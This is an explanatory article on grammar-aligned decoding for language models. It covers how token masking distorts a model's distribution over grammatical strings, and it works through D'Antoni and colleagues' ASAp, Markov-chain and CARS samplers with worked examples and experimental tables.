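# Loris D'Antoni and Grammar-Aligned Decoding for Large Language Models

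## How forcing a grammar on a language model distorts its output

Grammar-aligned decoding is the task of drawing text from a language model so that every output obeys a formal grammar and the valid outputs keep the relative probabilities that the model gives them. "Aligned" refers to those probabilities, not to human values. The task arises when another program reads the model's output, because a database rejects a query with a missing bracket and a compiler rejects a program with a misspelled keyword. Developers therefore often block, at each step of generation, every continuation that would break the grammar. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that this restriction also changes how often valid outputs appear relative to one another, and can favour strings to which the unrestricted model gives very little probability.

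Kanghee Park, Jiayu Wang, Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, Nadia Polikarpova and Loris D'Antoni wrote the paper. They posted it on 31 May 2024 and presented it that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. D'Antoni works on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a user's stated requirements. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2015, according to UC San Diego's *Great Department, Great People!* (2025), and then spent nine years at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He moved to UC San Diego later in 2024, after the preprint appeared. Polikarpova already worked there, and the two had hoped since 2021 to collaborate there.

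The paper is part of a wider project funded by the US National Science Foundation. In *Aligning Code-Generating Models with Formal Specifications*, D'Antoni, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Polikarpova (2024) summarise the project's aim as sampling code from "P(LLM|Constraint)", the model's distribution given that the constraint holds. Common methods sample from a different distribution.

### Grammars, rejection and masking

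A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token, appends it and repeats, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete string w is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

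P(w) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules that fixes exactly which strings are valid. Take the rule

Start → s | t | (bvand Start Start)

where the vertical bars separate alternatives and "bvand" is an operation on two strings of bits. Repeated rewriting of "Start" produces s, (bvand s t), (bvand s (bvand t t)) and infinitely many longer expressions, all with matching brackets. Let L be the set of valid strings under some grammar, and P(L) the sum of their probabilities. P(L) is then the chance that the model, running freely, happens to write something valid.

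The simplest way to get valid output is rejection sampling, which lets the model generate freely, discards any string that breaks the grammar, and tries again. Because it never alters a string, the valid strings occur in exactly the proportions that the model gives them. If the model satisfies the grammar with probability P(L), each valid string takes 1/P(L) attempts on average, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand runs needs about a thousand complete generations for each usable output. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Parser Already Knows* that a fixed number of attempts also doesn't guarantee a valid string.

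Grammar-constrained decoding, or masking, avoids the waste by intervening at every token. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) describes it as applying a Boolean mask, a list with a 1 for every token that the grammar permits next and a 0 for every other. The sampler sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and draws a token. A parser that runs alongside the model works out the mask. This is hard because the model's tokens do not line up with the symbols of the grammar. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) explains, one token may span several symbols or cover only part of one, so "bvand" may well be split across several tokens. Masking engines such as XGrammar are now built into widely used serving software. The newest method, from *Efficient Grammar-Constrained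 Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), finds the whole mask with one check per step and runs at nearly the speed of unconstrained generation.

Masking thus gives valid output in a single run, with almost no extra computation. Its weakness is that the parser checks only whether each token can still lead to a valid ending, so the mask doesn't reflect how probable those endings are. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes this limitation, though it also builds on masking.

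Researchers knew of the general problem before 2024. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Under masking it produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg...". The fragment "mortg" has five letters, so it is allowed, but every natural way of continuing it breaks the rule. Lew and colleagues contrasted masking with conditioning the model on the constraint, which makes early tokens more probable when they leave the constraint easy to satisfy later. Park and colleagues list the discovery of the bias among their contributions, which overstates their role given this earlier work. They did analyze the problem for grammars, name the quantity that masking ignores, and introduce an algorithm, ASAp, that estimates it from past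 samples.

### The target distribution and the exact rule for the next token

If masking gives the wrong distribution, there has to be a right one. Park and colleagues take it to be the model's own distribution restricted to valid strings and rescaled to sum to one:

Q(w) = P(w) / P(L) if w is in L, and Q(w) = 0 otherwise

Rejection sampling produces the target distribution, Q. Q divides the model's probability for each valid program by the same number, which preserves the ratios between them. If the model assigns one valid program three times the probability of another, the same ratio holds in Q. A sampler's fidelity is how closely its outputs follow Q.

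There is a further argument for Q, which rests on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are equal. For any distribution R that gives probability only to valid strings,

KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − log P(L)

The last term does not depend on R, so the left side is smallest when R equals Q. By this measure, no distribution over valid strings is closer to the original model than Q. Q can still be a poor distribution, because if the model gives more probability to bad valid programs than to good ones, so does Q.

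Not everyone who uses a grammar needs Q. Someone who wants a single well-formed answer may not care how often the other answers would have come up. Park and colleagues grant that the harm depends on the application, and they mention two where the distribution itself matters: generating random numbers and generating varied test cases for a program.

Sampling from Q one token at a time requires one more quantity, which the paper calls expected future grammaticality. For a prefix x, write c(x) for the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, ends with a valid string. Before anything has appeared, c is just P(L). After a complete valid string and its end token, c is 1. In between, it is an average over the possible next tokens v:

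c(x) = sum over v of P(v | x) × c(xv)

The exact rule follows in two steps. The total probability that Q gives to strings beginning with x is the probability of writing x in the first place, times the probability of finishing validly from there, divided by P(L). That is P(x) × c(x) / P(L). To get the probability that v comes next, divide the same expression for the longer prefix xv by the one for x. P(L) cancels, P(xv)/P(x) is simply P(v | x), and what remains is

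Q(v | x) = P(v | x) × c(xv) / c(x)

So the correct sampler weights each token by the model's probability for it times the chance that the model then finishes with a grammatical string. The denominator c(x) is the same for every v and only makes the weights sum to one. Alpay and Senturk (2026) derive the same rule from Bayes' theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* and identify it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way in probability theory to condition a random process on a future event.

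Masking uses the same formula but replaces every positive c with 1. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so c(xv) is positive exactly when some valid ending exists after v, and these are the tokens the mask allows. The sampler then weights them by P(v | x) alone. If two tokens have the same P(v | x), they are equally likely to be chosen, even if the model would finish validly once in a million runs after one and every time after the other.

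A masked step is therefore exact if and only if c has the same value for every permitted token, as Alpay and Senturk prove. A grammar can forbid many tokens without causing any distortion, provided that this condition holds. They also prove that in a single step, the KL divergence of the masked choice from the correct one is at most log Γ, where Γ is the largest c among the permitted tokens divided by the smallest.

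The errors compound over a whole string. Let Zᵢ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i, before rescaling. Masking divides by Zᵢ at each step, so it gives a valid string w the probability P(w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ). The target distribution instead divides every valid string's probability by the same constant, P(L). If the model gave much of its probability to forbidden tokens along a string, the product of Zs is small and masking makes that string too probable.

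### A grammar with seventeen valid strings

Park and colleagues illustrate the effect with a grammar small enough to check by hand. It accepts 00000 and the sixteen five-bit strings that start with 1, so L has seventeen members. Özgü and colleagues work through the example for a model that always writes five bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. P(L) is therefore 17/32, and the target distribution gives each valid string a probability of (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

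Both 0 and 1 begin some valid string, so the mask removes neither as a first bit, and the sampler picks 0 half the time. After a first bit of 0, the only valid string is 00000. At each of the four later steps, the model puts half its probability on 1, the mask deletes that half, and rescaling raises the probability of 0 to one. The sampler therefore outputs 00000 with probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times its target probability. The sixteen other strings get 1/32 each, a little over half their target probability.

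The exact rule treats the first bit differently. After a 0, the model finishes validly only if it generates four more zeros, so c(0) = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, while after a 1 every ending is valid, so c(1) = 1.

| First bit | Model's probability P | Future grammaticality c | P × c | Exact rule | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

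The two products add up to 17/32, which is P(L) again, and dividing each by it gives the fifth column. All of the distortion comes from the choice of the first bit, because after a 1 the mask removes nothing, and after a 0 only one continuation is allowed. The KL divergence of the masked choice from the exact one is about 0.75 in natural logarithms, well below the bound of log 16, which is about 2.77.

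Masking goes wrong because it ignores how much probability the model puts on the valid endings after each token. The number of valid endings matters only through its effect on that probability. A second example, from Alpay and Senturk, shows this with a language that has only two valid strings, "a" and "ba", one for each possible first letter. The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a", it stops, as the grammar requires, with probability 0.1. After "b", it writes the required "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. Masking outputs "ba" 40% of the time. The target gives "ba" 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 out of a total valid probability of 0.06 + 0.004, which is about 6%.

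### The same grammar with a real model

A uniform model has no task, so the example cannot show whether the distortion does any harm. Park and colleagues therefore tested the grammar on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, and prompted it for a binary string ending in 1. About 90% of its strings ended in 1 without a constraint, compared with about 30% under masking.

The drop again comes from the first bit, not from a shortage of correct strings, since eight of the grammar's seventeen strings end in 1. Starting with 0 makes sense if the model would otherwise write a string like 01011, and the mask permits it. But the only valid string that begins with 0 is 00000, which does not satisfy the request, and the mask starts to rule out bits only after the first one is fixed.

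A rough calculation suggests that most of this loss was avoidable. Suppose that Mixtral always writes five bits and ends nine strings in ten with a 1, whatever the first bit. Masked runs that open with 0 all fail, and those that open with 1 succeed nine times in ten, so a success rate of 30% means that about two thirds of the runs opened with 0. The exact rule, under the same grammar, would multiply the probability of each opening bit by its c. Since 00000 is only one of the strings that open with 0 and end in 0, c(0) is at most 1/10, while c(1) is 1. An opening 0 would then have a weight of at most 2/3 × 1/10, or 1/15, against 1/3 for an opening 1. At least five sixths of the strings would open with 1, and at least 75% of all strings would end in 1 as the prompt asked, compared with 30% under masking.

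This example uses one prompt and a grammar designed to expose the problem, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary grammars. But it shows that the bias can make output incorrect as well as less varied. The grammar did not include the prompt's requirement. The model met it through its own probabilities, which masking overrode.

### Why nobody can simply compute c

The exact rule is short, but it requires c, which is infeasible to compute for a neural language model. c(x) is a sum over all the valid ways to continue x, and their number grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, there are about 10⁵¹ continuations of ten tokens. The same problem arises even for very simple questions. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word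 "love", which requires a sum over nearly all possible texts.

An exponential number of terms does not always make c impractical to compute. Suppose a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the last token, and a finite-state machine can check the constraint. Then two prefixes have the same c if they end in the same token and leave the machine in the same state. There are only finitely many combinations of token and state, so for strings of bounded length a program can fill in a table of c values from the last position backwards. The calculation is even easier for the uniform model above, because its c depends only on how many forced bits are still to come. This method does not carry over to a neural model, whose next-token probabilities may depend on every earlier token. Two prefixes that are equivalent under the grammar can then have quite different c values, so a program cannot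 reuse one prefix's value for the other.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) turned this intuition into a theorem. For any logical formula over m true-or-false variables, the paper constructs a model that first writes m random bits, one truth value for each variable. If these values satisfy the formula, the model ends the string at once, and if not, it writes an extra symbol first. Each next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking one assignment is easy. The constraint is that the string must end at position m + 1. The probability that an unconstrained run meets it is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Computing that probability exactly would therefore reveal how many assignments satisfy an arbitrary formula. That counting problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any in a large class of counting problems for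 which no efficient method is known.

The constraint in this proof is very simple, requiring only that the text stop at a fixed length. A finite-state machine could check it. The difficulty therefore comes from the model, not the grammar, and a simpler grammar formalism would not remove it. Some constraints remain easy, as Pachet and Roy note. Requiring the text to begin with given words is easy because the model can start generating after them. The difficulty arises when a constraint applies to text that has not yet been generated.

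The theorem shows that computing c exactly is hard in the worst case over all models whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute. It does not prove that c is hard to compute for any particular trained model, and it does not address approximation. A crude way to approximate c is to let the model continue a prefix freely a hundred times and count the valid endings. This works tolerably when c is around one half. When c is one in a thousand, the count will usually be zero, and a sampler that relied on it would forbid a token that should remain possible. The sampler would also have to repeat this for every permitted token at every step. ASAp avoids these problems by starting from masking's assumption that c is 1 for every permitted token, then lowering its estimates as it learns from its own samples where the model would have left the grammar.

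## The 2024 paper's algorithm, its proof and its experiments

ASAp stands for Adaptive Sampling with Approximate expected futures. It follows the exact rule for choosing the next token, but replaces expected future grammaticality, c, with an estimate, written ĉ here, which it revises after every draw.

### One round of the algorithm

At the start, ĉ is 1 for every prefix that can still lead to a valid string and 0 for all others, so ASAp samples the first string as ordinary masking would. But ASAp also records the probabilities that the model gave to the forbidden tokens, which masking discards. It stores the finished string in a tree whose nodes are prefixes and whose branches are next tokens.

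ASAp then goes back along the string from its end to the root. At each node x on the way, it sets

ĉ(x) = sum over v of P(v | x) × ĉ(xv)

A forbidden token contributes nothing to this sum. A permitted token that leads outside the tree still has an estimate of 1, and one that leads to a stored node has that node's estimate. At the last node, the result is 1 minus the total probability of the forbidden tokens. Closer to the root, forbidden tokens further down the tree also lower the result.

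On the next draw, ASAp chooses token v after a stored prefix x with probability P(v | x) × ĉ(xv) / ĉ(x). Once the string leaves the tree, the sampler goes back to masking until the string ends. The update uses only probabilities the model has already computed, so it doesn't require another run of the model. The published algorithm repeats the round a chosen number of times and returns the last string. The earlier strings are used to build the tree, and each comes from a slightly different distribution. Park and colleagues built ASAp as an extension of Transformers-CFG, an existing masking library.

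To illustrate the update, suppose the uniform model's first draw under the grammar with seventeen valid strings is 00000. After 0000, the model puts half its probability on a forbidden 1, so the estimate at that node falls to 1/2, and it halves again at each node on the way up.

| Prefix | ĉ before the draw | ĉ after drawing 00000 | True c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
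| 00 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (empty) | 1 | 17/32 | 17/32 |

After this single draw, every estimate is exact, and the next string starts with 0 with the correct probability, 1/17. A first draw of 11111 would not have corrected the estimates. The grammar forbids nothing after a 1, so there would be no lost probability to pass back, and the estimate for the prefix 0 would stay at 1. The sampler would keep starting half its strings with 0 until it drew 00000, which takes two draws on average.

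More information can also make the sampler temporarily worse. With the same uniform model and a grammar that accepts only 00000 and 10000, masking is exact, because c is 1/16 after either first bit and the two errors cancel. If ASAp first draws 00000, the estimate for the prefix 0 drops to its true value of 1/16 while the estimate for 1 remains at 1, so the next draw is 10000 with probability 16/17. The KL divergence from the target distribution rises from zero to about 0.47. The sampler becomes exact again once it draws 10000, most likely on the next draw. Each estimate only ever improves, but the choice of token depends on the ratio between estimates, which can become less accurate when only one of them improves.

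### The two theorems

Park and colleagues first prove that ĉ(x) is never smaller than c(x), whatever strings the tree contains. For a prefix outside the tree, ĉ is 1 if a valid ending exists, and c can't exceed 1 because it is a probability. If no valid ending exists, both are zero. For a prefix inside the tree, ĉ is a weighted average of the estimates one token further on, with the same weights that define c. If none of those estimates is too low, the average isn't either, so the result extends from the edge of the tree up to the root. ASAp therefore never rules out a valid string, however few draws it has made.

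The other theorem is that ĉ(x) converges to c(x) for every valid prefix x as the number of draws goes to infinity. It assumes that the model eventually stops, meaning that the total probability of strings longer than n goes to zero as n grows.

The 2024 version of the proof starts from the gap between ĉ(x) and c(x). This gap is the probability that the model, continuing freely from x, would break the grammar at a place that the tree doesn't yet cover. By assumption, very long strings contribute almost nothing to the gap. There are only finitely many shorter strings, so it is enough to show that ASAp eventually reaches each place where one of them breaks the grammar. According to the proof, ASAp is at least as likely as the unconstrained model to reach such a place on any draw.

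A short calculation confirms that step. Along a path inside the tree, the probability of a draw is a product of factors P(v | x) × ĉ(xv) / ĉ(x). Each estimate in a numerator cancels with the denominator of the next factor. The first node y outside the tree has an estimate of 1, so ASAp reaches it with probability P(y) / ĉ(root), which is at least P(y) because ĉ(root) is at most 1. Beyond y, ASAp uses masking, which can only raise the probability of each permitted token. So if the model reaches a node once in a thousand runs, ASAp needs at most a thousand draws on average to find it.

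On 12 December 2025, Park and colleagues posted a revision that replaces this argument. The new proof picks a finite set of strings that accounts for all but a small part of the model's probability. It then shows that the chance of drawing each string's relevant prefix never falls below some positive constant, whatever the tree contains. Every such prefix must therefore be drawn eventually.

The revised proof is harder to read than necessary. It uses two distributions, P1 and P2, and an exponent r, none of which the paper defines, and it applies Hölder's inequality to bound sums of terms of the form P1ʳ × P2¹⁻ʳ. This looks like a proof written for a sampler that blends two language models. Setting r = 1 removes the second model and makes Hölder's inequality trivial, leaving a sound argument for one model.

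The revision also changes the conclusion about the estimates from convergence in probability, as in the 2024 version, to almost sure convergence, which is normally a stronger property. The two are equivalent here because the estimates never rise as the tree grows.

Neither version gives a convergence rate, but the same cancellation shows that the speed depends on how quickly ĉ(root) falls to P(L). If a complete string w is already in the tree, ASAp draws it again with probability P(w) / ĉ(root), whereas the target distribution gives it P(w) / P(L). Since ĉ(root) starts near 1 and falls only gradually, strings that ASAp has already found come up too rarely, and the surplus probability goes to branches it has not explored. The two-string grammar is a small example of this.

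The shortfall can be large when the model rarely produces valid output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a problem on which Llama 3.1 8B satisfied the grammar in 2 of 500 unconstrained runs. If P(L) is 0.004, in line with that count, and ASAp has lowered its root estimate to 0.1, every string in the tree still appears only 1/25 as often as it should.

### What the experiments measured

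The 2024 experiments used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Most of the problems came from SyGuS (syntax-guided synthesis), a standard format for problems whose solution is a program that belongs to a given grammar and satisfies a logical specification. Park and colleagues randomly selected 15 problems about strings, 15 about bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) and 6 about parsing English sentences. For each problem, they drew 2,000 samples with masking and another 2,000 with ASAp, sampling from the model's full distribution without the usual settings that favour probable tokens.

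One string problem asks for a function that turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "N.F." and reduces three other names to initials in the same way. The grammar allows the input, a few string operations, the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and only two constant strings, a space and a full stop. One bit-vector problem asks for a function of two four-bit numbers, s and t, whose output has a bitwise negation greater than t whenever t is not the largest signed value. The constant #x8 is a correct answer, since its negation is that largest value.

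The prompt for each SyGuS problem contained three solved examples but not the grammar, which only constrained the output. The examples can therefore conflict with the grammar. In the bit-vector prompt shown in the paper, the number seven is written as #b0111 in a solved example, but the grammar for the new problem accepts it only as #x7. A model that imitates the example will put much of its probability on a notation that the grammar forbids.

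The paper measures fidelity by computing an expectation from each sampler's output and comparing it with the value under the model's own distribution over valid strings. It sums the squared differences over the problems in each group. It also repeats the comparison on versions of Mistral-7B trained further on bit-vector and parsing problems, to test whether ASAp still helps when the model has learned the grammar better.

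| Problems | Number | Squared error, masking | Squared error, ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 15 | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| Bit-vectors | 15 | 1.852 | 0.802 |
| Parsing | 6 | 0.109 | 0.159 |
| Bit-vectors, after further training | 2 | 0.677 | 0.051 |
| Parsing, after further training | 4 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

ASAp reduced the total error by 45% on strings and 57% on bit-vectors. The error increased on parsing, but this means little because there were only six problems and both methods had small errors. ASAp's remaining error is still considerable. On the 15 string problems, it typically missed the expectation by 0.29, against 0.39 for masking, and the paper gives 0.45 as an example value of the expectation itself. The measured expectations average over all 2,000 draws, including early ones that were close to masking, so they somewhat understate how accurate ASAp had become by the end.

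Further training did not remove the bias from masking, and Park and colleagues found no significant change in how fast ASAp converged. They tested only two bit-vector problems and four parsing problems, only one of which was among the original six. They left out the string problems because there was too little data for training.

The results call for caution for two other reasons. "Grammar-Aligned Decoding" reports only one run of each experiment, because of the cost, and gives no error bars. It also estimates the target distribution, which could not be known exactly, from the valid strings the samplers produced, so a probable string that neither sampler found would be missing from the estimate.

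The paper also tracks KL divergence over windows of 500 samples. On the seventeen-string grammar, ASAp's divergence from the target fell to about zero within the first 75 draws, while masking's did not. Two of the string problems show the range of results on real tasks. On name-combine-4-long, ASAp converged quickly and masking stayed far from the target. On initials-small, the problem about "N.F.", both samplers missed the target expectation by a wide margin, but masking had the lower KL divergence.

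"Grammar-Aligned Decoding" attributes this to masking's bias, which happened to favour the most likely output. KL divergence, in the direction the paper uses, is high when a sampler produces strings that are improbable under the target, but it can stay low when the sampler leaves strings out. If the most likely string has a target probability of one half, a sampler that produces only that string has a divergence of just log 2, or about 0.69.

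### How many programs were correct

Fidelity to the model is a different goal from solving the problem, and Park and colleagues also counted how many of the sampled programs met their specifications. The two methods solved nearly the same problems. These are the counts for the twelve string problems that both solved at least once:

| String problem | Correct of 2,000, ASAp | Correct of 2,000, masking |
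|---|---|---|
| name-combine-4-long | 1,588 | 12 |
| name-combine-4-short | 20 | 11 |
| univ_1 | 67 | 40 |
| reverse-name-long | 1,981 | 1,859 |
| firstname | 1,960 | 1,997 |
| firstname_small | 1,754 | 1,997 |
| name-combine-2_short | 171 | 319 |
| initials_long | 540 | 1,584 |
| univ_1_short | 605 | 1,859 |
| dr-name | 357 | 1,654 |
| initials_small | 69 | 363 |
| lastname | 285 | 1,526 |

On a thirteenth problem, only ASAp found a solution, three times according to the table and once according to the text. Neither method solved the remaining three. (The table covers sixteen string problems, one more than the fifteen that the paper describes.)

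Masking produced more correct samples than ASAp on the string problems, but the size of its lead is unclear. The paper reports that ASAp produced 73% fewer, as a geometric mean over the problems that both solved. The printed counts for those twelve problems instead give a geometric mean of about 14% fewer, or about 45% fewer without name-combine-4-long. Masking also leads in total, with 13,221 correct programs to ASAp's 9,400 over all sixteen problems.

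The paper reports 38% more correct samples with ASAp on bit-vector problems, and the table's counts support this, with a geometric mean ratio of 1.39. ASAp did better on six of the seven problems that both methods solved, with 635 correct programs against 228 in the clearest case, and worse on one, with 143 against 227. The table lists only eight of the fifteen bit-vector problems, including one that neither method solved.

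Park and colleagues conclude that ASAp "has no strong effect on solving downstream tasks", but tends to give more correct programs where it converges well. Its underweighting of outputs it has already found may partly explain its poor results on the string problems. When masking gives a correct program in 1,997 of 2,000 draws, as on firstname_small, ASAp has almost no room to improve, and each draw it diverts to an unexplored branch is likely to produce a wrong program. But the model may also give wrong programs higher probability on some problems, in which case a perfectly faithful sampler would do badly too. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because ASAp had not converged on many of the problems.

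"Grammar-Aligned Decoding" names slow convergence as its key limitation. On some problems, the KL divergence had barely improved after 2,000 draws. With that many draws, rejection sampling is also a serious competitor, but the experiments compare ASAp only with masking. If a model writes a valid string once in 250 attempts, 2,000 attempts would yield about eight valid strings, all drawn from exactly the target distribution. At one in ten, they would yield about 200. To speed up ASAp, the paper suggests first filling the tree with a beam search, which follows several promising continuations in parallel, or sampling several tokens at once.

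## Later algorithms that sample faithfully at lower cost

No sampler is likely to be both exact and fast for every model. In Pachet and Roy's construction, the valid outputs are the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. A fast, exact sampler would therefore find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The methods that followed ASAp make different compromises. D'Antoni's group published one sampler that approaches the target distribution step by step and another that is exact but may take a very long time. A group at UCLA trained a small model to estimate c.

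### A Markov chain over valid strings

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods that start from any object and repeatedly make random changes to it, under rules that bring its distribution closer to a desired one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, by Emmanuel Anaya Gonzalez, Sairam Vaidya, D'Antoni and three others, applies a standard method of this kind, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The sampler draws its first string by masking. At each step, it cuts the current string w at some position, keeps the part before the cut and lets masking write a new ending. This gives a proposal w′, which replaces w with probability

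α(w, w′) = min{1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]}

Here q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. If the sampler rejects the proposal, it keeps w. After a chosen number of steps, it returns the current string.

The general Metropolis–Hastings formula has the target distribution Q where this one has P. The two are equivalent because Q(w) is P(w)/P(L), so the unknown constant P(L) cancels in the ratio Q(w′)/Q(w). The sampler can compute everything else from the model's next-token probabilities. The q terms compensate for masking's bias by making the sampler less likely to accept strings that masking proposes too often.

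The paper tests three rules for choosing where to cut. "Uniform" gives every position the same chance. "Priority" favours positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. "Restart" always cuts at the beginning, so each proposal is a completely new string.

Under Restart, q(w′ | w) is simply the masking probability of w′, which is P(w′) divided by the product of its Zs. The acceptance probability then reduces to the new string's product of Zs over the old one's, or 1 if that ratio is larger. In the grammar with seventeen valid strings, the product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other string. The sampler therefore always accepts a move away from 00000, but accepts a move to it only one time in sixteen. With the uniform model, the probability that the current string is 00000 develops as follows:

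| Steps | Restart | Uniform | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.461 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.425 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.336 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.233 | 0.059 |

Uniform is slower because only one of the six possible cuts in 00000 is at the beginning, and any later cut produces the same string again.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the distance between the sampler's distribution and the target never increases from one step to the next, and that it goes to zero as long as the sampler sometimes cuts at the beginning. ASAp lacks this property, as the two-string grammar showed. The distance is total variation, half the sum of absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. It can't increase because a step leaves the target unchanged, and applying the same random step to two distributions never moves them further apart.

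The paper gives no rate of convergence, but one is easy to derive for Restart. Masking gives every valid string w at least the probability P(w), which is P(L) × Q(w), so each step multiplies the distance to the target by at most 1 − P(L). In the example, this factor is 15/32, and the distance in the Restart column is multiplied by exactly that much at each step. If P(L) is 0.004, ten steps are guaranteed to reduce the distance by only about 4%, so experiments are needed to show whether a short chain works on such a grammar.

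The experiments reused the 2024 benchmark problems with Llama 3.1 8B. These are the factors by which ten steps lowered the KL divergence, as geometric means:

| Rule for the cut | Compared with masking | Compared with ASAp |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.11 | 3.99 |
| Priority | 2.42 | 5.08 |
| Restart | 5.07 | 8.70 |

Restart did best even though its proposals ignore the current string. This fits the calculation above if masking often goes wrong near the beginning of the string. The comparison with ASAp was made after ten steps, when ASAp has hardly begun to converge. ASAp can also reuse its tree for later samples, whereas the Markov chain needs ten more proposals for each new one.

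The paper's appendix lists a top-p of 0.9, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, although it describes the settings as allowing the full vocabulary. If the experiments used this value, they did not meet the convergence proof's requirement that the sampler be able to reach every valid string.

### Exact sampling by ruling out invalid branches

Users of a Markov chain must choose how many steps to run, and they can't tell from the output whether they ran enough. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces an exact method, CARS, that avoids this problem. D'Antoni is again a co-author, and the paper appeared at ICML, another major machine-learning conference.

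CARS keeps a tree like ASAp's, but lets the model generate tokens without grammar constraints once a string leaves the tree. If the finished string is invalid, CARS discards it. Either way, CARS then goes back through the string and rules out every token the grammar forbade at each position, including tokens the model did not sample. It subtracts their probability from the tree, so later attempts never enter those branches.

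To see why this is exact, let r be the total probability of the strings that CARS has not yet ruled out. On the next attempt, each such string w comes up with probability P(w)/r. CARS never rules out a valid string, so each attempt divides the probability of every valid string by the same r and keeps their ratios as they are in the target distribution. This holds even though r falls from one attempt to the next.

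ASAp doesn't sample exactly from the model's distribution over grammatical strings. Once a string leaves the tree of prefixes ASAp has already sampled, the algorithm goes back to masking, which divides each allowed token's probability by a normalizing constant, Z. The product of these constants differs between strings, so masking distorts their relative probabilities. CARS instead discards a run when the model picks a token that breaks the grammar, where masking would have forced a different token.

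In the grammar with seventeen valid strings, the first attempt succeeds with probability 17/32. If the model writes 01101, the second bit breaks the grammar, so CARS rules out all eight strings that begin with 01. That leaves 24 strings, so the next attempt succeeds with probability 17/24.

An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, would do equally well here, because it rules out the prefix at which a discarded string broke the grammar. But if the first string is 00110, the older method rules out only the four strings that begin with 001, for an acceptance probability of 17/28. CARS also rules out those that begin with 01, because the grammar also forbids a 1 in the second position, which raises the probability to 17/20. If the model instead writes 00000, which is valid, CARS returns it and rules out all fifteen invalid strings, so every later attempt succeeds.

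The difference is much larger with a real vocabulary. On one SyGuS problem, the grammar allowed a single first token, and CARS ruled out the other 128,255 with one check. Parys and colleagues counted the attempts each method needed to produce 100 valid files in three formats, with a limit of 2,000 attempts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. "First token only" is a simplified CARS that rules out tokens only at the first position.

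| Method | JSON | SQL | XML | JSON, grammar in prompt | SQL, grammar in prompt | XML, grammar in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Markov chain, ten steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejection sampling | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | >2,000 | 413 |
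| First token only | 601 | 1,960 | 893 | 874 | 1,560 | 275 |
| CARS | 130 | 1,004 | 440 | 475 | >2,000 | 215 |

On XML without the grammar in the prompt, CARS needed 440 attempts, while plain rejection sampling did not succeed within 2,000. CARS sampled exactly with less than half the computation of the ten-step Markov chain. Its gain over plain rejection sampling is smaller when the model already tends to follow the format. For database queries, CARS needed 1.11 attempts per query and plain rejection sampling needed 2.06. The KL divergence of CARS on those queries was about half that of the Markov chain and less than a third that of masking. The divergence of CARS was above zero because a finite set of samples never matches a distribution perfectly.

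CARS failed on SQL test files when the prompt included the grammar, with both Llama and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With Llama, the simplified version succeeded after 1,560 attempts, which is puzzling because CARS rules out everything the simplified version does and more. The paper doesn't explain this.

CARS also did poorly when the grammar required each SQL test file to set a timeout of 60,000 and the prompt gave no example of such a line. It accepted fewer than one attempt in a thousand, and plain rejection sampling never produced a valid file in 2,000 attempts. If a grammar requires an unusual token at position 20, a run generates nineteen tokens freely before it can fail there. Runs with different openings fail in different parts of the tree, so each failure rules out very little. Parys and colleagues recommend an approximate method in such cases.

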